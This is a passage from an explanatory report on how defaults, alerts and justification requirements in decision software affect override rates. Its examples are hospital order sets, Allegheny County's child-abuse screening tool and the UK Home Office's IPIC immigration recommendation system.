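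### A platelet count switched on and off again

At the Penn State Milton S. Hershey Medical Center, a teaching hospital with about 550 beds, doctors order transfusions through order sets, screens that group orders doctors often place together. The set for platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, includes a platelet count after the transfusion. At first this test was "optional", meaning a doctor who wanted it had to select it. The hospital then made it "preselected", so the order went through unless the doctor deselected it. About three months later, the hospital made the test optional again.

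Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2015) found in *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* that doctors ordered the test with 91 of 1,312 transfusions (7.0%) while it was optional, 746 of 1,256 (59.4%) while it was preselected, and 54 of 717 (7.5%) after the hospital made it optional again. The small difference between the two optional periods could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

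A reversal is stronger evidence than a single change, which may coincide with a wider trend such as the growing caution about opioids. Another cause could explain the Hershey figures only if it began in week 15 of the study, when the hospital turned the default on, and ended in week 28, when it turned the default off. Olson and colleagues also report that recommendations about the test did not change in the periods around the switch.

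The hospital dropped the default because clinicians objected that the extra tests required too many blood draws from central lines, the tubes that run into a large vein, and so raised the risk of infection, especially for patients with cancer and blood diseases. The one remaining rival explanation is that this worry might have discouraged the test by itself. But the worry would have had to bring orders down to almost exactly the old rate, and it can't explain the original jump. Orders also rose in the red-cell set, where the hospital preselected a hematocrit, a test of how much of the blood consists of red cells. Doctors ordered it with 8.3% of transfusions before the change and 57.5% after, and the hospital never reversed that default.

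The return to 7.5% is also evidence about why doctors had accepted the test. If they had concluded from the preselected box that a count was worth having, some would have kept selecting it themselves, just as the surgical residents in Memphis kept prescribing 20 tablets after their default was removed. Doctors at Hershey showed no sign of doing so. They may still have taken the default as advice while it was on the screen, or they may not have noticed the item. Olson and colleagues favour something close to the second explanation, writing that doctors followed the order sets "with little thought". They add that residents place most of the orders at Hershey and may question a default less than doctors with settled habits would.

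The extra click may have led some doctors to keep the test, but they deselected it on 41% of their platelet orders in the middle period, so it stopped few who were determined to avoid it. The default ended because of complaints. Many clinicians left the test in place on individual orders while others argued that it put patients at risk, and an administrator who looked only at the 59% of orders that kept the test would have missed the dispute.

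Olson and colleagues counted a test only if the doctor ordered it within five minutes of the transfusion, so a doctor who was relying on the next morning's routine blood test was counted as ordering none. The 7% therefore probably understates how many patients had their platelets checked, and some of the additional tests may have duplicated ones the patients would have had anyway.

Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, reviewed this study and 17 others from hospitals. They excluded pop-up alerts and examined 24 changes to the screen that didn't interrupt clinicians. Nineteen of the 24 (79.2%) improved care, including all nine changes to defaults. One of the nine automatically stopped antibiotic orders after 48 hours unless a doctor renewed them, and antibiotic use fell by 25%.

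That record is less impressive than it looks. Raban and colleagues rated only one of the 18 studies as having a low risk of bias, and that study tested an added pharmacist's comment, not a default. They also counted an outcome as improved if it moved in the direction the study intended. By that standard, the platelet default counts as a success even though the hospital withdrew it over fears of infection. So does the Penn opioid default, which left the average number of tablets unchanged.

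The review also covers two studies that mainly changed the effort of placing an order. One hospital removed hydroxyethyl starch, an intravenous fluid, from the order set for new intensive care patients. The share of patients who received it fell from 54.1% to 3.1% and stayed low for 42 months. Another hospital abolished the recurring order for daily laboratory tests, so doctors had to order each day's tests by hand. Testing fell by 8.5% at first but returned to its old level within a year. Doctors who wanted daily tests evidently got used to the extra work. With the starch, either doctors didn't want it enough to look for it or their opinion of it changed during those years, and the before-and-after figures aren't enough to tell which.

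### Palliative care unless someone cancels it

Kate Courtright and colleagues tested a default for whether seriously ill patients should see a palliative care specialist, who treats symptoms and helps patients decide what they want from their treatment. The trial enrolled more than 34,000 patients with chronic lung disease, dementia or kidney failure at 11 US hospitals (Raeke, 2024, *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*).

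All 11 hospitals began with their usual practice, in which doctors had to order a consultation themselves. They then switched, in a random order, to a system that ordered one automatically for every eligible patient. An alert in the patient's record told clinicians about the order, and they had up to 24 hours to cancel it, according to the PAIR Center, the University of Pennsylvania research group behind the trial. Because the hospitals switched at different times, the researchers could compare hospitals with and without the default during the same months. A general trend is therefore much less likely to explain the results than it is at Yale or in the checkbox study.

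Under usual care, 16.6% of patients received a consultation. When it was ordered by default, 43.9% did, and they received it 1.2 days sooner on average. Clinicians cancelled the order for fewer than 10% of patients. Length of stay, the primary outcome, didn't change. More patients went from the hospital to hospice, and mortality stayed about the same.

Courtright takes the low cancellation rate as a sign that the default was "generally acceptable to clinicians". That acceptance looks rather passive, because most patients in usual care, where clinicians had to order a consultation themselves, didn't get one. For a large group of patients, clinicians would apparently neither have ordered a consultation nor cancelled one. Some clinicians may have been undecided, or glad that someone else had raised the subject, and others may have missed the alert.

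An uncancelled order also didn't guarantee a consultation. Fewer than half of patients got one even with the default in place, possibly because the hospitals had too few specialists (the trial neither required nor forbade them to hire more). Clinicians who expected a long wait might have seen little point in cancelling. Among patients who received a consultation only because of the default, the researchers estimate that it shortened the median stay by 9.6%. This secondary analysis is weaker evidence than the main result, but it applies specifically to the patients whose care the default changed.

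Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a version that took more effort to refuse. They randomly assigned 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients in total, to usual care or default palliative care referrals. Every Sunday an algorithm scored the patients due in the following week on risk factors drawn from national guidelines. In the seven clinics with the default, clinicians received a message about each patient who scored above the threshold. To stop the referral, a clinician had to reply within 48 hours and was asked to give a reason. Otherwise a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment.

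Clinicians let the default palliative care referral stand for 265 of 296 patients (89.5%). The most common reason for opting out was that the patient wasn't ill enough to need the visit. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in the clinics with default referrals had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% in the other eight clinics. Parikh and colleagues found no improvement in patients' reported quality of life, though many patients didn't complete the questionnaires. Among patients who died, 6.5% in the default-referral clinics had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the others.

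A clinician who did nothing had accepted the referral, but the patient then had to agree to a visit when a nurse phoned. Clinicians stopped about one referral in ten. Of the 265 patients whose clinicians let the referral stand, 166 agreed to a visit and 99, more than a third, did not. Patients have other reasons for refusing, such as having too many appointments already, and the nurse may not have reached everyone. Even so, the difference is what one would expect if clinicians accepted many of the referrals simply by not responding.

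| Default order | Share without the default | Share with the default | Override rate | Action needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug | 75.3% | 98.4% | 1.6% | Tick a box |
| Platelet count | 7.0% | 59.4% | 40.6% | Deselect the test |
| Hematocrit | 8.3% | 57.5% | 42.5% | Deselect the test |
| Palliative care, hospitals | 16.6% | 43.9% | Under 10% | Cancel within 24 hours |
| Palliative care, cancer clinics | 8.3% | 43.9% | 10.5% | Reply within 48 hours, with a reason |

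The lowest and highest override rates in the table both come from screens where a single click was enough. Clinicians in the cancer clinics had to write a reply to opt out, and they did so about as often as those in the hospitals, who only had to cancel. At least across this range, overrides don't become rarer as they take more effort, because the differences between the orders outweigh a few clicks or a short message. Doctors had a reason to avoid an unnecessary blood draw and little reason to insist on a brand. Isolating the effect of effort would require testing the same order on different screens, which none of these studies did.

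### Reasons that colleagues can read

Some hospitals ask for a reason before an order can go ahead. In the simplest version, the clinician chooses one from a list. *Improving Blood Transfusion Practices in a Community Hospital Setting* describes an alert of this kind, which appears when a clinician orders red blood cells for a patient whose hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, is above 7 grams per decilitre. The director of the blood bank receives regular summaries of the reasons clinicians chose.

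A stricter form is the accountable justification alert, which prompts clinicians to give a reason in their own words and shows it to their colleagues. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (Brown, Zelch and colleagues, 2022) examined three pilot studies of such alerts in Chicago primary care clinics. Each pilot targeted orders that may go against guidelines: opioids, risky drug combinations in older people, and tests that older people often don't need, such as prostate cancer screening for men of 76 and over.

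When a clinician orders, for example, an opioid for a patient who meets the criteria, a pop-up warns her about the risks, suggests alternatives, and tells her that she will have to justify the order if she continues. She can cancel the order at that point. If she continues, a text box appears when she signs, and what she types goes into the record of the visit. The alert does not strictly require a reason, however. If she leaves the box empty, the order still goes through, but the record reads "No justification was given for prescribing an opioid", an unflattering note that other clinicians can see.

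The clinician places her order before one of these alerts appears, so the log records what she wanted before the system recommended anything, which a pre-filled field doesn't do. If she then cancels, she didn't already agree with the recommendation, unless the order was a slip. She either changed her mind or gave way to avoid the text box and the note.

Brown and colleagues report that accountable justification has reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory infections, many of which antibiotics don't help. One of the trials behind that claim (Meeker and colleagues, 2016) covered 47 primary care practices. Sant'Anna, Vilhelmsson and Wolf's 2021 review, *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings*, lists it among the trials with statistically significant positive results. But the trial also tested emails comparing doctors with their peers and alerts suggesting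 alternative treatments. The review gives a single result for all three methods, so it doesn't show how much accountable justification contributed.

A fall in prescribing also would not show why doctors prescribed less. According to Brown and colleagues, the alert is meant to slow clinicians down, prompt them to reconsider, make the order feel unusual, and raise the prospect that peers will see a poor explanation. A doctor who reconsiders and decides against the antibiotic has reached induced agreement. One who still thinks the patient needs it but drops the order to avoid defending it in the record is closer to friction acceptance. The alert encourages both responses, which may help reduce antibiotic use but makes it hard to infer doctors' opinions from their orders.

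Typing a reason was optional. Clinicians entered one in 64% of encounters and otherwise let the "no justification" note stand. They typed one for 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the alerts about drug combinations and 21% of the alerts about unnecessary tests. The remaining alerts ended in an empty box or a cancelled order. The shortest reason was two characters long. The average was about 29, nearly twice the 15 extra keystrokes and clicks in the New York opioid study. No clinician complained to the help desk.

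Brown and colleagues collected 560 of these reasons from 50 clinicians. Many were a diagnosis or symptom, sometimes a single word such as "anxiety". Others included context, such as that the patient had already tried other drugs or that "benefits outweigh risk". Some referred to a conversation with the patient, in one case with just the word "discussed". Three physicians rated whether each reason justified the order. They judged 29% likely to be appropriate, 6% likely to be inappropriate, and 65% uncertain. For new opioid prescriptions, 78% were uncertain.

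Two-thirds of the orders were not necessarily bad. A doctor may have excellent grounds for an opioid but write only "acute pain" because she is about to see the next patient, and the raters saw only what she wrote. They had to discuss 70% of the reasons before settling on a rating, so the text was often too thin for even experts to agree on immediately. A file full of typed reasons is therefore weak evidence of careful thought. The same is true in offices that require reasons from other staff, such as the UK's immigration caseworkers.

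Sant'Anna and colleagues favour strategies that engage clinicians over passive ones such as defaults, which clinicians may never notice and which may not change their habits. Platelet counts fell straight back to 7.5%, which supports the point about habits. But a text box doesn't guarantee much engagement either if clinicians can enter one word or leave it blank.

### Orders the software will not accept

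The strictest design is a hard stop, which prevents an order from going through. *Implementation and Evaluation of an Alternative Electronic Health Record Tool* describes one for children who have cancer or are receiving stem cell transplants. For a child who weighs 25 kilograms or more, the software blocks any order for more than one unit of red cells. For smaller children, the limit is 10 millilitres per kilogram. A clinician who thinks the child needs more has to contact the blood bank.

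The disagreement then happens outside the software, so the log of electronic orders would show perfect compliance with the limit even if clinicians phoned the blood bank ten times a day. As in the benefits office example, the software lacks an override path.

Strom and colleagues tested a near-absolute block in a trial published in 2010. The block changed what clinicians prescribed, which would count as a success by the measure used in most of the studies above. But the researchers ended the trial early after the block delayed treatment for some patients.

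The earlier model leaves this harm out because it counts only the burden that overriding places on the user. When a doctor spends minutes getting past a block, the patient also waits longer for the drug. The harm falls mainly on the few patients for whom the blocked order was the right one. A hospital could cut bad orders substantially and still hurt these patients, and its prescribing figures would not show it.

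Hospitals can make overriding easier as the situation becomes more urgent. *Patient Blood Management for Platelet Transfusion*, a review of how hospitals should manage platelets, recommends that electronic orders require a justification for exceptions and repeated doses, but that clinicians keep an immediate override for major bleeding. The extra steps then apply to orders that can wait. For this to work, the order form has to let the clinician declare an emergency before it requires a justification.

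### Drug alerts that clinicians dismiss

Most warnings in hospital software are much easier to get past. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, or a dose outside the usual range, an alert interrupts her, but she can often close it with one or two clicks. Clinicians override between 46% and 100% of such alerts, depending on the study, according to a 2020 review cited by Raban and colleagues. Up to 100% of those overrides were appropriate.

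The second figure explains much of the first. Raban and colleagues also cite tests of hospital software in which alerts appeared for 89% of medication orders that were safe according to guidelines. A doctor is right to dismiss a warning about a safe order, so if most warnings are of that kind, good judgement will produce a high override rate. The software's threshold for showing an alert can almost entirely determine that rate. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts, of which 90 are irrelevant, and dismisses all 90 along with 3 of the 10 that matter. Her override rate is 93%. If the hospital removes 80 of the irrelevant alerts, she will dismiss 13 of the remaining 20, and her rate will fall to 65% even though her judgement hasn't changed.

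Frequent false alarms may make the problem worse in the meantime, because clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts begin to dismiss them without considering whether they apply, a habit known as alert fatigue. Like the caseworker who clicks Accept without looking, these clinicians take the quickest way to the next screen, but the log records their clicks as disagreement rather than agreement. So a 90% override rate doesn't prove that a hospital's doctors think for themselves.

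Override rates for defaults and alerts also cover different sets of orders. A default applies to every order, including those where the doctor would have chosen the same option anyway. An alert usually appears only after a doctor orders something the software is set to flag, so its override rate excludes orders that fit the software's rules from the start.

To see how much these differences matter, suppose the benefits office removes the pre-filled "Low" and lets the caseworker pick a priority level herself. A warning appears only when her choice differs from the recommendation, which happens in 30 of her 100 files. As before, seeing the recommendation changes her mind in 10 of those 30, and she still disagrees in the other 20.

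| Design | Recommendations counted | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled field, supervisor must countersign changes | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Warning after she chooses, supervisor must countersign | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Warning after she chooses, one click to dismiss | 30 | 20 | 67% |

Her opinion of the recommendations is the same in all three rows. Counting only the files where she first chose differently raises her override rate from 5% to 17%, and making the warning easy to dismiss raises it to 67%. The interface can therefore contribute as much to a high override rate as to a low one.

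## Child-abuse hotline screening in Allegheny County

The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a rule for its riskiest cases similar to the one in the invented benefits office, where a caseworker needs a supervisor's countersignature to change a pre-filled priority level. Hotline staff still override the pre-set decision in roughly a fifth to two-fifths of cases, depending on the period and the counting method.

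State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. About four in five referrals concern other problems, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and the law lets the county decide whether to investigate them. Staff "screen in" a referral to open an investigation or "screen out" the referral to close it without one. Since August 2016, they have made this choice with the help of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each referral using the county's records on the family, including earlier child-welfare reports, criminal history and use of public benefits.

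### What the screener sees

A call screener talks to the caller and looks up the members of the household in the county's databases. This took 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned. She then runs the tool, which gives the referral a single score from 1 to 20, based on the child with the highest risk. She recommends a decision, and her supervisor makes it.

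Most scores are only advice, but at the two extremes the software also pre-selects the decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), gives the rules in force in April 2024:

- **High-risk protocol:** the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is younger than 16. The default is to investigate.
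- **Low-risk protocol:** the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7. The default is not to investigate.

In both cases the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the number, so she can't tell an 18 from a 20. A supervisor can override either default.

The county has changed these rules before. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, report that until October 2019 the low-risk protocol applied only to scores of 10 or less in households where every child was at least 12. They also give the age limit for the high-risk protocol as "16 or under", so the two documents differ on 16-year-olds. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use but lists no thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the April 2024 rules still apply.

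### Reconciling the override rates

The tool's first version flagged a referral as a "mandatory" or "auto" screen-in if the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or higher. Despite the name, this was a default, and a supervisor could approve screening the referral out. This version had no low-risk protocol.

Reported override rates for this default range from about a quarter to 39%. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports 61% concurrence with automatic screen-ins, so staff overrode 39%. The county's 2024 summary reports that supervisors overrode about a quarter, citing a 2018 paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff screened in 66% of flagged referrals and so overrode 34%.

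| Period | Default | Override rate | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated, from a 2018 paper | Investigate | About 25% | Mandatory screen-ins that supervisors overrode |
| August 2016 to December 2017 | Investigate | 34% | Flagged referrals where staff had a choice |
| December 2016 to November 2018 | Investigate | 39% | Referrals marked for automatic screen-in |
| From October 2019 | Investigate | 18% | Children under the high-risk protocol |
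| From October 2019 | Don't investigate | 19% | Children under the low-risk protocol |

Timing may explain part of the difference. A paper published in 2018 can't cover the whole period to November of that year, so its one-quarter figure probably comes from the tool's early months. If so, overrides became more common over time, which would fit with the 34% falling between the other two figures.

The figures may also count different referrals. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that until September 2017, staff typically screened out new reports about families who already had an open case. If the county's 61% includes these reports, some of its overrides reflect that practice rather than doubts about the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded referrals with open investigations and those that staff were legally required to investigate, so their 34% is the best single estimate for the first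 version.

The two later figures, from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, count children rather than referrals, so a family with three children can count three times. They also include families with open cases, who made up 15% of the sample and whose new reports staff now usually screen in. If these families made up 15% of each protocol group and staff screened in all of them, the override rate for the remaining children would be about 21% under the high-risk protocol and 5% under the low-risk one. Families with open cases are probably rarer among low scorers, so the low-risk rate without them should be between 5% and 19%.

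### How much the default changed

To compare decisions with and without the default, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince calculated which children reported before the county had any tool would have fallen under each protocol. Adjusted for differences between the two periods, the share of children screened in rose from 55.8% to 77.2% for the high-risk protocol and fell from 33.0% to 25.5% for the low-risk protocol.

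If the tool never stopped a high-risk referral from being investigated, about 56 of every 77 acceptances were unaided agreement, and the other 21 were induced agreement or friction acceptance.

Some children had scores that the tool labelled "high" but did not meet the conditions for the protocol. Their screeners saw the score, but the software did not pre-select a decision. The adjusted screen-in rate for these children fell from 52.8% to 51.6%, a change that could be due to chance. The increase therefore appeared only where the software pre-selected the decision. This suggests that the default caused it, although the protocol also covers the most worrying cases, where a warning alone might persuade staff. A later section explains how comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off can help separate these explanations.

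All of these are before-and-after comparisons across a gap of more than three years. The county changed several other policies in the meantime, and the later period includes the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they can't fully separate the tool's effect from these changes.

### When the scores were wrong

For more than two years, the tool miscalculated some scores because its database queries sometimes returned zero for facts about a family's past. A household with a long history could look as if it had none. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that the fault lasted until February 2019 and tended to make scores too low, and that screeners didn't know about it.

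De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the scores the model should have produced, and found that staff decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Referrals that should have had a mandatory flag went to investigation at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

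Nobody at the hotline could see the correct scores. If staff had followed only the screen, referrals with the same displayed score would have had the same screen-in rate. The rates differed, so staff must have been using other information that was related to the correct score. They had the caller's description of the family's situation, and the databases still held the correct versions of the facts that the tool was reading as zero. Many of the screeners had also learned to judge referrals before the tool existed.

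This is good evidence of independent judgement, but it doesn't show that screeners noticed the errors. A screener who never looked at the score would also make decisions in line with the correct score, because she would read the same family history that the model should have used. But staff didn't ignore the tool altogether. Among referrals whose correct score warranted a flag, the screen-in rate rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards.

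The recalculated scores may also exaggerate the match a little. They were calculated from later records, and some details, such as the identity of the alleged perpetrator, can change as a case develops. If investigations prompted some of those updates, a few referrals may have higher "correct" scores because staff screened them in. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that such changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

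Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners' additional information was sound. Investigators never see the score. Among the families they visited with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they opened cases for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is not a fully independent check, because investigators could consult some of the same records as the screeners.

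Most of this evidence comes from referrals without a default. A screener who saw a score of 13 and recommended an investigation went against the score, but that took no more effort than following it. The flags that appeared by mistake are a better test of the default. Staff screened in 57% of those referrals, compared with 66% of all flagged referrals, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags.

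Staff were therefore more likely to override a flag when it was wrong, even though screening the referral out required a supervisor's approval. They still let more than half of the mistaken flags stand. Some of those decisions were probably right, since a family with a correct score of 17 may well need a visit. Others may have been friction acceptances, and these figures don't distinguish the two. Unlike the planted errors in a later section, the fault also affected some kinds of family more than others, because it could only erase history for families that had some on record.

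### Newer screeners and reluctant ones

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff had coped with the fault because they had learned the job without a score, and they wondered whether newer colleagues would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this using referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. Screeners counted as senior if they had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after. Among referrals with the same score and similar circumstances, senior screeners screened in far more than newer screeners did, and newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely.

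However, Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience made screeners better at compensating for wrong scores. Newer staff may agree with the tool more because it helped form their idea of a serious case, much as the surgical residents in Michigan took the pre-filled number of pills as the right amount. That would be induced agreement, though newer staff evidently still consider the rest of the case file.

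Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed the screeners at work for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). According to the county's 2024 summary of the results, some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback about the tool.

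Frequent overrides are consistent with these accounts, because the 34% is only a minimum for how often screeners disagreed. The interviews don't count how often screeners gave in, so we can't tell from them how much higher the true figure is. Pressure and extra work are separate reasons for giving in. A simpler screen would reduce the work of overriding, but it wouldn't help a screener who worries about what her manager will think.

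The same interviews contain evidence that screeners used independent judgement. They worked out what had probably happened in a family from the details of the allegation, and used that account to decide whether to trust the score. They didn't know which facts the model used or how it weighted them, so some reran it with slightly different data to see what changed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls this a collaborative "game" to learn more about the tool.

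### Overrides and racial disparities

Researchers disagree about whether overrides make the hotline fairer to Black families. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) concludes that they do. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, the study found racial bias in the decisions the tool would have made alone, and that workers reduced this bias by overriding erroneous decisions. The county had adopted the tool partly to correct bias among its screeners.

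In a GroupLens blog post of the same title (2022), the researchers add that workers narrowed the racial gap whether or not they intended to. One worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the family's present situation. If criminal records raise Black families' scores more often than White families' scores, ignoring old convictions would narrow the gap even if the screener never thinks about race.

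Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan (2023) give the tool more of the credit. According to the county's 2024 summary, they estimate that the tool narrowed the gap between Black and White children's screen-in rates among the highest-risk referrals from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. The county concludes that the tool is reducing racial disparities. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built it, so their estimate would benefit from independent confirmation.

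Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that, among children who met the conditions for the high-risk protocol, staff screened in 58.7% of Black children and 51.6% of White children, after adjustment, before the protocol pre-set the decision. Afterward, the rates were 77.6% and 78.3%. A default that applies to everyone with the same score seems to have made their treatment more equal.

These findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compare staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff using the tool with staff who did not have it. Staff using the tool could produce smaller disparities than either the tool alone or staff without it.

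The harder disagreement is over whether to compare only children with similar scores. This comparison shows whether staff treat equally scored families equally, but it doesn't examine the scores themselves. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's unadjusted figures for all children, the gap between Black and White children's screen-in rates nearly doubled, as the rate rose from 49.0% to 56.6% for Black children and from 42.2% to 43.2% for White children. After adjustment for risk category and other characteristics, the gap narrowed from 5.0 points to 3.4, a change that could be due to chance.

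The doubling doesn't prove that the tool made disparities worse, since more referrals had high scores in the later period and the county had changed its rules on families with open cases. But critics who think the scores are biased have little reason to accept a comparison that adjusts for those scores. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also point out that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a narrower gap isn't necessarily fairer.

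### Why supervisors override so often

Staff at the Allegheny County hotline often override the pre-set decision, even though doing so requires a supervisor. One likely reason is that involving the supervisor adds less work than it seems to. Hornby Zeller Associates explain that hotline supervisors review every recommendation, whereas the supervisor in the invented office reviews only the files that the caseworker changes. A hotline screener who disagrees with the default therefore doesn't send the file to an additional person. She may still have to justify her disagreement, which could be the extra work that some screeners disliked, but none of these studies measured how long that takes.

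Screeners have also spent about half an hour on a referral before the score appears, so they often have an opinion by then, whereas a doctor who opens an order form with 12 pills already filled in may not. The county's 2024 summary cites similar evidence from Colorado, where Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that hotline staff relied less on an algorithm when they had better information from other sources. It also notes that in Chouldechova's study, screeners' decisions matched their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they matched the tool's score. Those ratings are a record of unaided judgement if screeners gave them before seeing the score, but screeners who gave them afterwards may have chosen ratings that fitted a decision they had already made.

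Low confidence in the tool probably contributed too. In Hornby Zeller Associates' surveys, half of the screeners said they were confident that it assessed risk accurately, and 72% thought that a score occasionally seemed wrong. Their main worry was that it couldn't take into account a family's circumstances, such as services already helping them. But there were only about twenty screeners, and the surveys didn't link individual screeners' confidence to their decisions. Doubts about the tool may have led screeners to override it, or the doubts may have come from seeing scores that the case file contradicted.

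Some overrides may not reflect disagreement with the tool's score. The hotline screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after the agency introduced the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is because the agency investigates as many as its resources allow. A supervisor with too few investigators might screen out a flagged family even though she agrees it is at high risk, and the log would record this as an override.

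Override rates also appear to have fallen after the county replaced the mandatory flag with the high-risk protocol in November 2018, from 34% to perhaps 21% when families with open cases are excluded. Supervisors reviewed recommendations and screeners could search the records in both periods, so neither explains the fall. The county had fixed the scoring fault by the later period, which should have left fewer mistaken flags to override. The screeners probably also included more people who had never worked without the tool. The new screen also showed only the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number that staff could question.

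## Immigration enforcement recommendations at the UK Home Office

Researchers can debate override rates in Allegheny County because they have data on staff decisions. The UK Home Office, which is in charge of immigration, has disclosed much less about the software that recommends people for enforcement action. The best evidence is a set of staff training manuals, which show what a caseworker must do to accept or reject a recommendation but not how often each happens.

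The software, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), began as a pilot in 2016. It applies fixed rules to records on people who may be liable to detention or removal, and uses no machine learning. The records cover nationality, travel documents, criminal offences, signs of poor health and, for some people, data from GPS tags. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), a complaint from a London campaign group to the data protection regulator, reconstructs how IPIC works, largely from redacted manuals that the Home Office released in October 2024.

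IPIC has separate modules for at least six kinds of enforcement work. Privacy International had to infer the purposes of some modules from other government documents because of the redactions.

| Module | What IPIC recommends people for | Can staff put a case on hold? | Time to change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns preparation | Steps towards removal from the UK | Yes | 5 days if accepted, 20 if rejected |
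| Failed EU Settlement Scheme cases | Probably detention or removal | Yes | Until the next weekly batch |
| Digital reporting | Reporting digitally while on immigration bail | Yes | 5 days if accepted, 20 if rejected |
| Reporting and offender management | Voluntary departure, emergency travel documents, or detention when they report | Yes | 5 days if accepted, 20 if rejected |
| Tracing | Action against people who have absconded | Yes | 5 days if accepted, 20 if rejected |
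| Interventions and sanctions | Sharing their details with bodies such as the health service | No | Not known |

### Accepting and rejecting on the IPIC screen

In the returns module, a caseworker sees tabs on the person's documents, reporting record, family, vulnerability, barriers to removal and so on. Her instructions are to consider this information and the Home Office's casework databases before deciding. She can accept the recommendation without explaining why, but to reject it she has to answer the question "why do you want to reject this case" by choosing from a drop-down menu. She can also put the case on hold for a short time, but that requires a reason from a menu too.

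Accepting therefore takes one selection and rejecting takes two, not counting any clicks to open a menu or confirm a choice. That makes IPIC a default-acceptance interface. It is a mild one because nothing is pre-selected and an ignored recommendation doesn't take effect by itself, unlike a palliative care referral, which goes ahead unless someone cancels it.

According to the manuals, caseworkers must give a reason when they reject a recommendation, but in the returns module they don't have to write anything. They can choose "reason not listed" from a menu and leave the box for further comments blank. The module for failed EU Settlement Scheme cases works the same way. The exception appears to be the sanctions module, where a caseworker whose reason isn't on the list must add an explanation. Other accounts have described a broader requirement. Press reports have referred to a mandatory written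 explanation, and Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) stated that officials "have to provide an explanation" when they reject.

This justification requirement is lighter than the one in the invented benefits office, and unlike the hospital alerts, it doesn't put an unflattering note in front of colleagues. According to the returns manual, it is meant to help find faults in the rules or the data, but it may not do this well. Privacy International reports that the Home Office's own evaluation of IPIC found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and that it recommended changing the list. When a caseworker picks that option and leaves the box empty, she takes only a few seconds to give her reason, and whoever maintains the rules learns almost nothing from it.

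A few seconds is also very little compared with the time it takes to read the tabs and check the databases. If the caseworker does both before every decision, one extra menu choice is unlikely to change many decisions. She would save more time by skipping the checks. She can accept a case without reading anything, but to reject it on specific grounds she has to find something wrong with it, such as a pending asylum claim. The time spent looking for a reason is then part of the effort of overriding, even though a count of clicks doesn't include it.

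The time she has to change her decision in IPIC also depends on what she chose. In the returns module, she has 5 days to reverse an acceptance and 20 to reverse a rejection. The Home Office may have a practical reason for this, since a case can't move forward while the decision is still open, but it makes a mistaken acceptance harder to correct than a mistaken rejection. The Spanish police software in the next section restricts corrections in one direction even more.

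The digital reporting module has the same time limits, and its instructions tell staff to reverse an acceptance only if somebody has made a mistake. Privacy International found no guidance on when to reverse a rejection. The time limits matter only if caseworkers revisit their decisions, and the complaint has no figures on how many do.

### Work in other systems

Accepting and rejecting a recommendation both create further work outside the IPIC screen. The Home Office told the regulator that accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. In the digital reporting module, staff who accept a recommendation must then set the person up to report digitally. When a caseworker rejects a recommendation, the returns manual requires them to update the other databases so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again.

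| Returns module, except where noted | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Checks beforehand | Tabs and casework databases | Tabs and casework databases |
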